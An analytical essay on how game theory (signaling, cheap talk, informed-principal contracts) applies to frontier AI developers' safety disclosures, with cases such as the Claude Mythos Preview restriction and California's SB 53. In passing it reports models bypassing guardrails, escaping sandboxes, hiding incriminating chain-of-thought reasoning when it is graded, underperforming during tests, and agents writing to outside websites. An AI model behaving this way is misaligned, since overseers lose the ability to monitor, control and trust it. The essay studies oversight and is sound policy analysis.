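# Safety disclosure when AI developers know more than their overseers

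## What developers know and their overseers do not

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models, called frontier models. These *developers* test each model during training and again before release, record what went wrong, and largely decide for themselves how much of this to publish. Most of what they publish is either a *safety framework*, which sets out the company's rules for when a model is too dangerous to train, use or release, or a *model report* (also called a system card or model card), which describes one model's tests and safeguards.

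Other people have to act on these documents. A regulator may have to decide whether to step in before a release, a hospital may have to decide whether to let the model read patient records, and an investor may have to estimate what the company is worth. An *overseer* is anyone who must act on a developer's safety information without having it first-hand. This includes members of the public, since they vote and use the products.

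The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international group of experts, treats this imbalance as a separate problem from the immaturity of the science. Even if researchers understood AI models perfectly, developers would still know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, while policymakers often would not. Developers may withhold this information for legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping a model secure, or to hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed data. Outsiders who know only that information is being withheld cannot tell which is the case.

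### The private information

The results that worry governments most come from tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers test whether a model could help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer systems, or carry out AI research on its own, and their safety frameworks base safeguards on the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a capability threshold. They added stronger safeguards as a precaution. Outsiders know this because the companies announced it. Few outsiders have assessed whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because little of the necessary information is public.

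Developers also run far more tests than they write up. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had bypassed guardrails, broken out of closed test environments (sandboxes) or otherwise done things an outside evaluator would find problematic. Many were not yet public. The figure comes from unnamed sources and should be read with caution, since some of it reflects red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke misbehavior. Anthropic's model report for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, gives a rate of 1.5% for attempts to escape a sandbox, in experiments where the model could not finish the task any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. A raw count is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs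 and the conditions of each, both of which the developer has.

Training methods are harder for outsiders to ask about, because they may not know which details are important. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehavior. If training scores the reasoning itself, a model may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally scored the reasoning while training several released models. It showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, a safety research group, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI that the damage was probably small, but had at first struggled to judge the main claims because the draft left out crucial facts. OpenAI then filled in most of the gaps,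 but did not publish how much reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) the models had gone through, a commercially sensitive figure that its staff knew. The figure mattered to the argument because the error affected only a small part of the training, and a small part of an enormous run can still be more training than almost any published experiment on the question has used.

*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company has also released it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which applies the term only to use that stays within the company, explains why regulators have so much trouble observing it. Outsiders can learn about a released model regardless of what its developer discloses, because users complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze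 it. They have no such evidence about a model used only inside the company. Such a model may also run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, such as access to the company's code or the ability to launch training runs. Kwon and Casper contrast regulators' limited view of internal deployment with their oversight of nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data.

The gap between what developers know and what their overseers know may be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that insiders are debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently. If a company did so, outsiders would lose the evidence that a release normally brings, just when the models had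 become most capable. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) lists what developers could report instead.

The inventory should also include near misses, in which a model did something it should not have, or tried to, and nobody came to harm. With no victim to complain, often the only trace is a log file. Mills's September total includes both failed and successful attempts, and most of the episodes had caused no known harm outside the companies. Even activity that leaves public traces can go unannounced. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites.

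Overseers need these items at different times. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on putting California's frontier AI law into practice, points out that many governments will want confidence in a model's testing before they allow its deployment, and incident reports once a model has done serious harm. A bank that builds on the model has narrower questions than governments do.

| Information | Who needs it | For what decision |
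|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability results | Regulator | Whether a release should wait or carry conditions |
| | Deployer | Which users to admit and what filters to add |
| Failed and unpublished tests | Regulator, deployer | How far to rely on the passes that the developer did publish |
| Training methods | Regulator, outside researchers | Whether a safety test still measures what it was built to measure |
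| Internal deployments | Regulator | Whether to inspect a model that may never go on sale |
| | Investor | How much risk the company carries on its own premises |
| Near misses | Regulator, deployer | Whether to change safeguards before someone gets hurt |
| | Public | How much oversight to demand from legislators |

### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

Game theorists have a standard framework for such situations, which John Harsanyi developed in the late 1960s. The developer's *type* is what it privately knows about itself. In the simplest case there are two types, a developer whose model is safe and one whose model is risky. The overseer does not know which type it faces but has a *prior*, the odds it gives each type before receiving any information. Bayes' rule determines how much new information changes those odds.

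Suppose an overseer thinks that 80% of new models are safe. A test passes 95% of safe models and, because it is imperfect, 30% of risky ones. Out of 1,000 models, 800 are safe and 760 of those pass; 200 are risky and 60 of those pass. The overseer learns that a particular model has passed. Its belief that the model is safe should now be

$$P(\text{safe}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.8\times 0.95}{0.8\times 0.95+0.2\times 0.3}=\frac{760}{820}\approx 93\%.$$

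Had the model failed, the belief would have dropped to 40 in 180, or about 22%.

If developers of both types would put out the same press release announcing that their model is safe, in place of the test, all 1,000 would do so. Of these, 800 would have safe models, so the belief would stay at 80%, however the release was worded. A message changes a rational reader's belief only as far as one type is more likely than the other to send it. Some reviewers already quantify this kind of reasoning. The Redwood Research reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence had removed 80% of the extra concern that news of the training error would otherwise have caused.

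The probabilities of a test's results are fixed, but a developer chooses its messages knowing that the overseer will draw conclusions from them. Each side's best move therefore depends on the other's. In an *equilibrium*, neither side can do better by changing course. Every type of developer sends the message that serves it best given how the overseer will respond, and the overseer responds as well as it can given its beliefs, which follow by Bayes' rule from what the developers actually do. In a *pooling* equilibrium, all types act alike, as with the press release, and the overseer learns nothing. In a *separating* equilibrium, the types act differently, so the overseer can tell them apart. Mixed cases, in which only some types act alike, are common.

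The definition does not determine what an overseer should believe after receiving a message that no type ever sends, because applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. The theorist has to supply an assumption about that belief, and many results depend on which one.

How much an overseer can learn also depends on the kind of message. A message is *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills in November that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us." This is cheap talk because a developer with no such intention could have said the same words. The term does not imply that the speaker was dishonest.

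A *costly signal* is an action that one type of actor loses less by taking than another. OpenAI said in September that it had paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and such a pause is expensive. But if a careless developer would lose no more from the pause than a careful one, and would gain as much goodwill, both would pause and the overseer still couldn't tell them apart.

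*Verifiable evidence* is information that a developer can withhold but cannot fake. Test results come close to this ideal when the developer gives an outside laboratory the model itself and the laboratory runs its own tests. A percentage in a model report is less verifiable, since most readers cannot rerun the experiment. The confidential reports on internal use that new laws in California and New York require have the same weakness. Kwon and Casper note that regulators there receive summaries of risk assessments without the underlying data, and have no independent technical means of checking them.

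### When the regulated company is the principal

In much of economics, the *principal* hires the *agent*, who does the work and knows more about it. Myerson (1983), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, studied the case in which the principal has the private information. A "mechanism" is a set of terms that specify who reports what and what happens as a result. *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* (2022) defines the setting as one in which a player with private information proposes the mechanism to replace the status quo. The principal is therefore whoever proposes the terms, regardless of who holds legal authority.

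By that definition, a regulated company can be the principal, and in frontier AI it often is. GovAI describes California's law as leaving developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check the claims. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may define their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, within the limits of the underlying law. Developers write these terms knowing things about their models that the regulator does not.

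Myerson identified a dilemma for the principal, the party proposing the contract. To keep its information secret, it must propose the same terms whatever it knows, but what it knows may affect which terms it prefers. A developer whose next model is about to reach a danger threshold has a reason to want that threshold set higher, while a developer whose models are nowhere near it has little reason to care. The choice of threshold can therefore reveal what the developer knows. In the standard analysis, the other side treats the proposed contract as a signal of the proposer's information and responds accordingly. *Opaque Contracts* (2023) summarizes this analysis before departing from it. An overseer who reads a safety framework only for its contents misses whatever the developer's choice of those contents reveals.

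### A safety score between 0 and 1

Two types are enough to define the terms, but questions about silence and partial reporting need more. Suppose every model has a safety score $s$, spread evenly between 0 (as dangerous as models get) and 1 (as safe as they get). The developer knows its model's score and the overseer does not. The overseer picks a level of leniency, also between 0 and 1, which might stand for how few conditions a regulator imposes or how much access a deployer grants. It wants the leniency to match the score. Too much exposes people to danger, and too little wastes a useful model. If the overseer's loss is the square of the mismatch, its best choice is the average score given everything it has learned:

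$$\text{leniency}=E[\,s\mid\text{what the overseer has seen}\,].$$

The developer simply wants as much leniency as it can get, whatever its score.

This is a simplification, and its most doubtful assumption is that the developer knows $s$. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how tests before release predict real-world behavior poorly and how models sometimes underperform when they are being tested. It is safer to treat $s$ as the developer's best estimate, based on evidence the overseer has not seen.

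With no information, the overseer expects a score of 0.5 and sets leniency at 0.5 for every model. If a trustworthy inspector announces whether each model scores above or below 0.6, the overseer can set leniency at the average score of each group, which is 0.8 for models above 0.6 and 0.3 for models below it. Since 40% of models are above and 60% below, average leniency is still 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. But the safer models now get more of that leniency, and the average squared mismatch between leniency and score falls from about 0.083 to about 0.023.

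The inspection is still too crude to distinguish a developer with a score of 0.55 from one with a score of 0.05, so both get 0.3. The first would gladly pay to prove the difference, while the second would prefer no closer inspection.

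## Telling a credible safety claim from mere talk

An overseer learns nothing when a developer says its score is 0.55, because a developer with a score of 0.05 would say the same. A press release has the same problem, since both types of developer would put it out.

### When words alone carry information

Talk is more credible when too much leniency would also hurt the developer. A company may dislike conditions on a release and still not want to release a model that gets it sued. Suppose a developer with score $s$ wants leniency of $s+b$ instead of the maximum, and its loss is the square of the difference between the leniency it gets and $s+b$. The bias $b$ is the difference between the leniency the developer wants and the leniency the overseer wants.

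Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that, in every equilibrium, a sender in this position in effect divides the scale into ranges and reveals only which range its score falls in. Exact figures aren't credible, because a developer with a score of 0.3 and a bias of 0.1 would claim 0.4. Ranges can be credible because exaggerating would then bring much greater leniency, which may be more than the developer wants.

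With two ranges split at a cutoff $c$, the overseer grants $c/2$ to developers that report the lower range and $(1+c)/2$ to those that report the upper one. A developer exactly at the cutoff must like both equally, or its neighbors would change their reports. Its ideal leniency therefore lies halfway between the two:

$$c+b=\frac12\left(\frac{c}{2}+\frac{1+c}{2}\right)\quad\text{so}\quad c=\frac12-2b.$$

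A bias of 0.1 puts the cutoff at 0.3. Developers below it report "low" and get leniency of 0.15, and the others report "high" and get 0.65. The average squared mismatch falls from 0.083 to 0.031 without any inspection, compared with 0.023 for the inspector who sorted models at 0.6. A bias of 0.05 allows three ranges. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the cutoff falls to zero and talk conveys nothing.

The ranges are also unequal. "Low" covers less than a third of the scale and "high" covers the rest, so the overseer learns more from an admission of danger than from a reassurance. Even this much communication isn't guaranteed, because, as Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, a "babbling" equilibrium always exists, in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to make any of them meaningful.

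A developer's bias varies with the subject. The developer and its government both want to keep foreign spies from stealing a model, so what the developer says about its own security gaps may be quite credible. Their interests differ more over whether to delay a profitable release by three months.

A comparison can be credible even when an absolute claim is not. In an example that Wolitzky takes from the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and wants to sell one of them, no matter which. Praising both would be useless, but the seller gains nothing by naming the wrong one as better, so the buyer can believe the ranking, and the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a developer might honestly tell an overseer whether its model is more worrying in biology or in hacking, if either answer would bring the same amount of scrutiny. Wolitzky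 points out that the result is fragile, because a speaker with even a slight private preference between the answers may give the preferred one whether or not it is true.

A further complication is that warnings about AI reach several audiences. A developer may want regulators to think its model harmless and customers to think it powerful. In private, the developer can tell each group what it wants that group to believe. A public statement reaches both, and Wolitzky shows that opposite biases toward two audiences can cancel out, making honesty the best policy. The biases don't always cancel, though. If customers and investors reward a frightening claim more than regulators punish it, the developer gains by making the claim whether or not it is true. An admission of danger then loses the extra credibility it had when the regulator was the only listener.

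Some warnings don't help outsiders tell one company from another. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recounts that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The public may have learned something from the signatures about what people in the industry believed, but because all three signed, it could not learn which company would act on that belief.

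*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum between talk that anyone can fake without consequence and evidence that nobody can fake. A developer risks little by making a false claim about next month's product if nobody will remember it, but much more if an auditor will compare it with the logs. Frontier developers release models often and under close scrutiny, so an overseer can also track which companies' earlier claims held up.

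### When a costly act informs

A safe developer whose word isn't enough can try a costly signal. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained the logic using education. In a simple version of his example, half the workers produce 1 for an employer and half produce 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. Schooling doesn't make anyone more productive, but a year of it takes the better workers half as much effort as the others. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with a year and a half of schooling and 1 to everyone else, only the better workers find the schooling worthwhile, so the employer identifies every worker correctly.

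The same arithmetic works for safety testing. Let being believed safe be worth 10 to a developer and being believed risky be worth 2. Each unit of outside testing costs a safe developer 1 and a risky one 2, perhaps because testers keep finding things that the risky developer then has to explain or repair. If overseers treat any developer with $e$ units of testing as safe and the rest as risky, the types separate when

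$$10-2e\le 2\quad\text{(the risky developer stays out)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 10-e\ge 2\quad\text{(the safe one tests)}.$$

Any requirement from 4 to 8 units satisfies both. At 4 units, the safe developer gives up 4 and keeps 6. The risky developer would get 2 whether it tested or did nothing, and the usual convention is to assume that it does nothing.

This is possible because of the *single-crossing condition*, which requires that, at every level of testing, a safe developer needs less extra reward than a risky one to compensate for one more unit. Here the safe developer needs 1 and the risky developer needs 2. On a graph of testing against reward, a curve joining the combinations that a safe developer likes equally is always flatter than the risky developer's, so the two can cross only once. If both types needed 1, a risky developer would match any amount of testing that a safe one was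 willing to do.

Safe and risky developers can differ in how much they gain from being thought safe, rather than in what a signal costs them. A risky developer that passes for safe may face an accident later, so it may value the good opinion less and be willing to spend less to get it. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) examines an extreme case in which senders can publicly throw money away. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks had shown earlier that this option can expand what talk alone achieves.

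Spence observes that the signal can fail even where single crossing holds, if no suitable amount of it is on offer. If testing came only in packages of 3 units and 9 units, risky developers would buy the small one as well (10 − 6 leaves them 4), and safe developers would refuse the large one (10 − 9 leaves them 1).

A costly act can also become a formality. Suppose 80% of developers are safe and an overseer who can't tell them apart values each at the average, 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. If the overseer assumes that anyone with fewer than 3 units of testing is risky, all developers will buy 3 units. Even the risky ones end up with 2.4, which is more than the 2 they would get without testing. The overseer still can't tell who is safe, despite all the testing. Spence describes job requirements of this kind, which persist although they serve no function. A long model report could become one if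 every developer published it and readers were reassured simply because it existed. Its contents might still be useful, but readers would learn nothing from the fact that it was published.

Signaling can also leave the safe developer worse off. In this example, it would have received 8.4 if nobody tested, but with testing it keeps only 6. It gains from distinguishing itself through testing only if fewer than half of all developers are safe, because the average opinion is then worth less than 6. Developers in a trusted industry therefore have good reason to prefer that nobody starts testing.

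### What to believe after an unexpected act

Suppose no developer tests and each receives 8.4. Then one developer unexpectedly buys a unit of testing. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the overseer should infer, because the purchase was expected to have zero probability. If the overseer takes it as a sign that the developer knows of a safety problem, no developer will ever test, and the overseer will never see evidence that could correct the belief.

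*Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987) proposed ways to rule out such beliefs. Under its *intuitive criterion*, the overseer asks which kind of developer could have gained from the unexpected test. A risky developer could not have gained, because even if the test convinced everyone that it was safe, it would end up with 10 − 2 = 8, less than the 8.4 it already had. A safe developer could reach 9, which is more than 8.4. The overseer should therefore conclude that the developer is safe. Once overseers reason this way, safe developers start testing and the arrangement without tests ends.

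The criterion also rules out excessive demands. If overseers insisted on 6 units, a developer could stop at 4.5 and point out that no risky developer would go that far, since 10 − 9 leaves only 1. With two types, only separation at the lowest sufficient amount survives, which here is 4 units. In *Lecture 3* of the same course, Wolitzky (2024) explains that with three or more types the criterion is too weak to select a single outcome. A stricter rule called D1 does so by attributing an unexpected action to whichever type would gain from it under the widest range of responses. The choice of rule can matter for safety warnings. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models rival laboratories and finds that an industry-wide silence can survive the intuitive criterion but not D1.

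The criterion treats a developer's test as if it came with a short speech ("only a safe company would do this"). A well-known objection, which Wolitzky calls the Stiglitz critique, is that if developers can make such speeches, everyone should expect them from the start. In the example, once one unit of testing proves safety, a developer that doesn't test gets 2 instead of 8.4. A risky developer would then happily pay 2 for that unit of testing to be worth 10. One unit therefore proves safety only while it is unexpected, and once everyone expects it, the amount of testing needed rises to 4 units.

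These rules apply only to acts that require the sender to give something up. *Selecting Cheap Talk Equilibria* explains that they have no power over messages that require no sacrifice, because any such message could already be in use, so none need be surprising. An unusually alarming press release is therefore not credible merely because it is unusual.

Wolitzky shows that if overseers must spend effort to notice a signal, good behavior by everyone cannot last. Overseers would stop checking, and risky developers would then stop behaving well. Checking is worth the effort only if some risky developers are slacking. As checking takes less effort, the share of risky developers who slack shrinks toward zero.

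### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not put on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could repair their software before models with similar skills spread.

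The announcement claimed that the model was dangerous and implied that the company would put safety ahead of sales. The evidence for the model's abilities goes well beyond talk. Outsiders can examine the repaired flaws that Anthropic named, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. For many of the unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the details. When it later reveals those details, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that the company didn't write them afterward. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This record would have been very hard for a developer to produce with an ordinary model.

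The company's motives are harder to establish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing." According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared it to announcing a bomb and adding "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million." In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man*, the technology writer Om Malik (2026) criticized the name, noting that a mythos is a story people receive without verifying it. The repaired flaws and the 244-page model report make this a weak complaint about the model's abilities, but it has more force as a complaint about how Anthropic asks the public to see the company.

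The reply is that withholding a product costs money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record in October by saying it had held Mythos back for four months. Some people with no such record to defend also thought the restriction reasonable, including the software developer Willison (2026) in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

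Neither executive's word settles much. A rival would be glad to call a true warning marketing, and a company that had staged the warning for publicity would also point to its sacrifice. But the two positions can be compared. Let $R$ be the revenue that a developer gives up by restricting a model, $M$ what it gains from the publicity and from selling limited access, and $D$ the value it places on the harm that the restriction prevents. It restricts the model if $M+D>R$. A careful developer has a larger $D$ than a careless one, so restriction is cheaper for the careful type, and single crossing holds. But the act separates them only if

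$$M+D_{\text{careless}}<R<M+D_{\text{careful}}.$$

Altman is in effect claiming that $M$ exceeded $R$. If so, a careless developer would also have restricted the model, as would a developer with a harmless one. Amodei's reply requires $R$ to be large enough that a careless developer would have sold the model.

There is reason to think $R$ was substantial. Mythos was a general-purpose model that, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, broadly outperformed Anthropic's two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* adds that its hacking skills came from general improvements rather than special training. Anthropic was therefore withholding a product it could have sold for ordinary programming and office work, and its competitors had those months to catch up.

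Other facts reduce the estimate. The partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, and Anthropic had already set the price they would pay once their free credits ran out, at $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model reads and $125 per million it writes. The credits were worth up to $100 million at Anthropic's own prices, so providing them presumably cost less. They work much like free samples, and would have cost a careless company no more. Anthropic also said from the start that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, and a delay postpones some sales without losing them. If the company was short of computing power at the time, it could not have served everyone anyway.

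Nobody outside Anthropic can put figures on $R$ and $M$. The case that the model was dangerous rests on the flaws and does not depend on these figures. The restriction should raise an overseer's opinion of Anthropic's caution somewhat, since a careful company was at least as likely as a careless one to impose it. The size of that increase depends on the missing figures. A regulator or prospective investor could ask for them, including the sales forecast for an unrestricted release and the computing capacity set aside to serve it.

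### Access for outside evaluators

Letting outsiders test a model may take the same staff time and computing power from every developer, but the testers are more likely to find problems in a risky model. In the previous section's test, 5% of safe models and 70% of risky ones fail. If each failure costs the developer 8 in delay and repairs, one evaluator costs a safe developer 0.4 on average and a risky one 5.6. Being believed safe instead of risky is worth 8, so the risky developer would still allow the test. With two evaluators whose errors are independent, its expected cost rises to 11.2 and it refuses, while a safe developer's expected cost is only 0.8. Setting itself apart by effort alone cost the safe developer 4. Access costs it less because most of the expense falls on risky developers.

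Giving outside evaluators access stops being a credible signal of safety if the developer can escape the consequences of a failure. A company that picks a lenient evaluator, allows only a few days of testing or can withhold the findings risks almost nothing, whether or not its system is safe. Access on those terms is close to cheap talk, even if the evaluators are honest.

Access can also support a developer's warning about its model. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, confirmed that Mythos had completed a simulated takeover of an entire computer network. The institute cautioned that real systems often have additional protections. Such a test could have exposed a developer that exaggerated its model's abilities, so allowing it was less risky for a developer that described them truthfully. The test is little help in judging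 how careful Anthropic is, because a careless company with an equally capable model would have passed it too. To judge Anthropic's care, an overseer would want to know whether evaluators also examined the safeguards and whether a bad result could have delayed the model's use.

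## Judging rules that the developer wrote for itself

A developer's safety framework usually determines whether a bad test result delays a model, and the developer writes that framework itself. This makes the developer an informed principal, meaning a proposer with private information. A framework produces little evidence until something triggers one of its rules, whereas an outside test produces evidence as soon as someone runs it. To judge a framework, an overseer has to ask which kinds of developer would have been willing to write it.

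### Proposing rules without revealing anything

Myerson's answer to the informed principal's dilemma begins with the *inscrutability principle*, which says that a proposer can offer the same terms whatever it knows without giving anything up. Suppose a safe developer would propose framework A, a risky one would propose framework B, and the overseer would accept either framework even knowing which type of developer proposed it. Either developer could instead propose one document that contains both frameworks and lets the developer choose one after the overseer agrees. The safe developer would choose A and the risky one B, so each would end up under the same rules as before, and the overseer would have no reason to refuse. *An Undominated Mechanism for a Class of Informed Principal Problems* (Balkenborg and Makris, 2015) points out that all types can therefore make the same proposal and still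 behave differently under it.

Real frameworks resemble these combined documents. A typical framework promises stronger safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold. A developer whose models are nowhere near the threshold can make the same promise as one whose next model is about to cross it, and readers can't tell them apart until a developer declares a crossing. The declaration therefore deserves more attention than the publication. The combined document works only if it is *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each type of developer does best by choosing the terms meant for it. If declaring a crossing triggers a long pause and not declaring one has no consequences, a developer with a borderline model has a strong incentive to decide that the model fell short.

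The principle also assumes that the fallback (what happens if the parties don't agree) doesn't depend on what they learn about each other. For AI companies the fallback is often legislation, and how strict the laws are depends on what legislators believe about the companies. *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* considers such situations, in which a party may publicly refuse a proposal just to signal something about itself. The best arrangement may then be one that some types of party refuse, a result the paper credits to Celik and Peters (2011).

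Suppose several companies draft a lenient common framework, and one with excellent safeguards declines to join and asks for a strict law instead. Legislators may infer that it has little to fear from inspection. If it had signed, they would have learned nothing about it, and it would have faced a law written for the average company. In such a case, concealment has a disadvantage, and an overseer should pay attention to who signs and who refuses.

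### Secrets that affect the other side

Some of what a developer keeps secret doesn't affect the overseer. For example, a developer may know how much staff time a quarterly report would take, but the overseer gets the same report either way. Economists call this the case of *private values*. In *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal*, Maskin and Tirole (1990) showed that the party proposing the terms then almost always does better than if the other side knew its secret. The other side only has to come out even on average, so the proposer can give it slightly too little in one case and make up for it in another.

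Safety is a case of *common values*, because what the developer privately knows directly affects the overseer's welfare. Granting lenient terms is a good decision for the overseer if the model is safe and a bad one if it is dangerous. A careful developer can't get the terms it deserves just by asking, because a careless one would ask for them too.

*Neutral Optima in Informed Principal Problems with Common Values* (Balkenborg and Makris, 2009) illustrates the difference with a manager who privately knows how efficient he is and proposes a contract to a firm's owner. If the owner's revenue depends only on how much the manager produces, every type of manager can offer to choose his own output and keep all the proceeds, and none gains by posing as another type. But if the same output is worth more to the owner when an efficient manager produces it, an inefficient manager may want to pass for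 an efficient one. The efficient manager then has to commit to more output than would be ideal, just to make imitation unattractive.

Maskin and Tirole (1992), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II*, worked out which agreements can arise under common values. Their benchmark is the *Rothschild-Stiglitz-Wilson allocation* (RSW), which gives each type of proposer the best it can get from a restricted set of terms. The other side must be willing to accept these terms whatever it believes about the proposer, and no type may gain by imitating another. They prove that a workable agreement can be an equilibrium if and only if every type does at least as well as it would under the RSW. Dosis (2016), in *On the Informed Principal Model with Common Values*, reports significantly different results, so the exact set of equilibria may depend on details of the model.

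In the testing example, where being believed safe is worth 10 and being believed risky is worth 2, the RSW separates the two types of developer with the least testing. The risky developer does no testing, and the safe one does 4 units and ends up with a payoff of 6. The overseer can accept this arrangement without forming any opinion about the developer beforehand, because it fully trusts only developers that have done the 4 units of testing.

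### When safe developers prefer to be vague

Suppose that developers may instead all publish the same vague framework. If $p$ is the share of developers that are safe, each then receives the average value,

$$10p+2(1-p)=2+8p.$$

This beats the 6 that a safe developer keeps after testing once $p$ exceeds 0.5, the same cutoff as before. A compromise doesn't change it. The overseer could leave risky developers with $2+x$, which would weaken their temptation to imitate and let safe ones test less, but it would have to recover the extra $x$ by trusting safe developers less. A safe developer's payoff then works out at

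$$6+\frac{(2p-1)\,x}{2p},$$

which rises with $x$ only if $p$ is above 0.5. Below that, the RSW is the only equilibrium outcome. Above it, the theorem allows many, including both the vague framework and the 4 units of testing.

The intuitive criterion would pick testing at any value of $p$. Mylovanov and Tröger (2025), in *Neo-Optimum*, object that this treats the proposer as only a sender of signals. They argue that a party that writes the terms also has some say over how others read them, so a proposal that leaves every one of its types worse off than an available alternative is implausible. In Spence's job market, their solution is either the separating outcome that requires the least education or the best pooling outcome, whichever the more productive worker prefers. For developers, that means testing when $p$ is below 0.5 and the vague framework when it is above.

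In a well-trusted industry, safe developers would choose a vague framework too, so a vague framework is neither a sign that its author has something to hide nor a reason to feel reassured.

### Adding a penalty

Testing is an expensive way for a safe developer to prove itself because it costs a risky developer only twice as much. A framework can do better by including a penalty that the developer pays only if a serious incident occurs. Suppose the chance of an incident is 0.02 for a safe developer and 0.20 for a risky one. If overseers trust any developer that accepts a penalty of $F$, the risky developer stays out when

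$$10-0.20F\le 2,\quad\text{so}\quad F\ge 40.$$

With a penalty of 40, a safe developer expects to lose 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 and keeps 9.2. The vague framework leaves it with more only if $p$ is above 0.9. In general, if a safe developer loses a fraction $r$ of what a risky one loses under a safeguard, it gives up $8r$ to distinguish itself from the risky one, and it prefers vagueness when $p$ exceeds $1-r$. Here $r$ is one tenth, and for testing it was one half.

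The framework's weak point is that the penalty may be hard to collect. A penalty of 40 is five times the 8 that a developer gains from being believed safe, and a company may not have that much, especially after a disaster. If nobody can collect more than 20, a risky developer expects to lose only 4, so it will accept the penalty in order to gain 8. The framework then has to require 2 units of testing as well, which raises a safe developer's expected cost to 2.4.

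Undiscovered incidents have a similar effect. If overseers learn of only half of all incidents, the penalty has to double to 80. The safe developer's expected cost stays at 0.8, but the larger penalty is even harder to collect.

The right to revise the framework does more damage. Suppose risky developers notice trouble coming and rewrite the rule in time in three cases out of four, while safe developers leave it unchanged. A risky developer's chance of paying falls from 0.20 to 0.05, so the penalty has to rise to 160. A safe developer's chance of paying stays the same, so its expected payment rises to 3.2.

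| What backs the framework | Expected cost to a safe developer | Share of safe developers above which it prefers vagueness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units of testing | 4 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 40 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Penalty of 20 and 2 units of testing | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Penalty of 160, where risky developers usually revise in time | 3.2 | 0.6 |

A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will accept any of these penalties in good faith, and the overseer will then trust it too much.

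### Fines for breaking one's own rules

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, turns self-written frameworks into something like these contracts. It requires large developers to publish a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the law sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Before the law, a careful developer could back a precise promise with little besides its reputation. Now a developer that makes a precise promise also risks a fine, and the risk is greater for developers that are more likely to break the promise.

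But the fine is small. Suppose a risky developer has a 20% chance of breaking a given promise and paying the maximum once. The expected fine is $200,000, which deters the developer only if looking safe is worth less than that. Repeated violations could add up to more, but a single large customer's contract could easily be worth more than $200,000. The developer also writes the rule that determines when it pays. A company that promises only to "consider" a pause can hardly violate its framework by not pausing, so the law gives developers of every type a reason to prefer loose wording.

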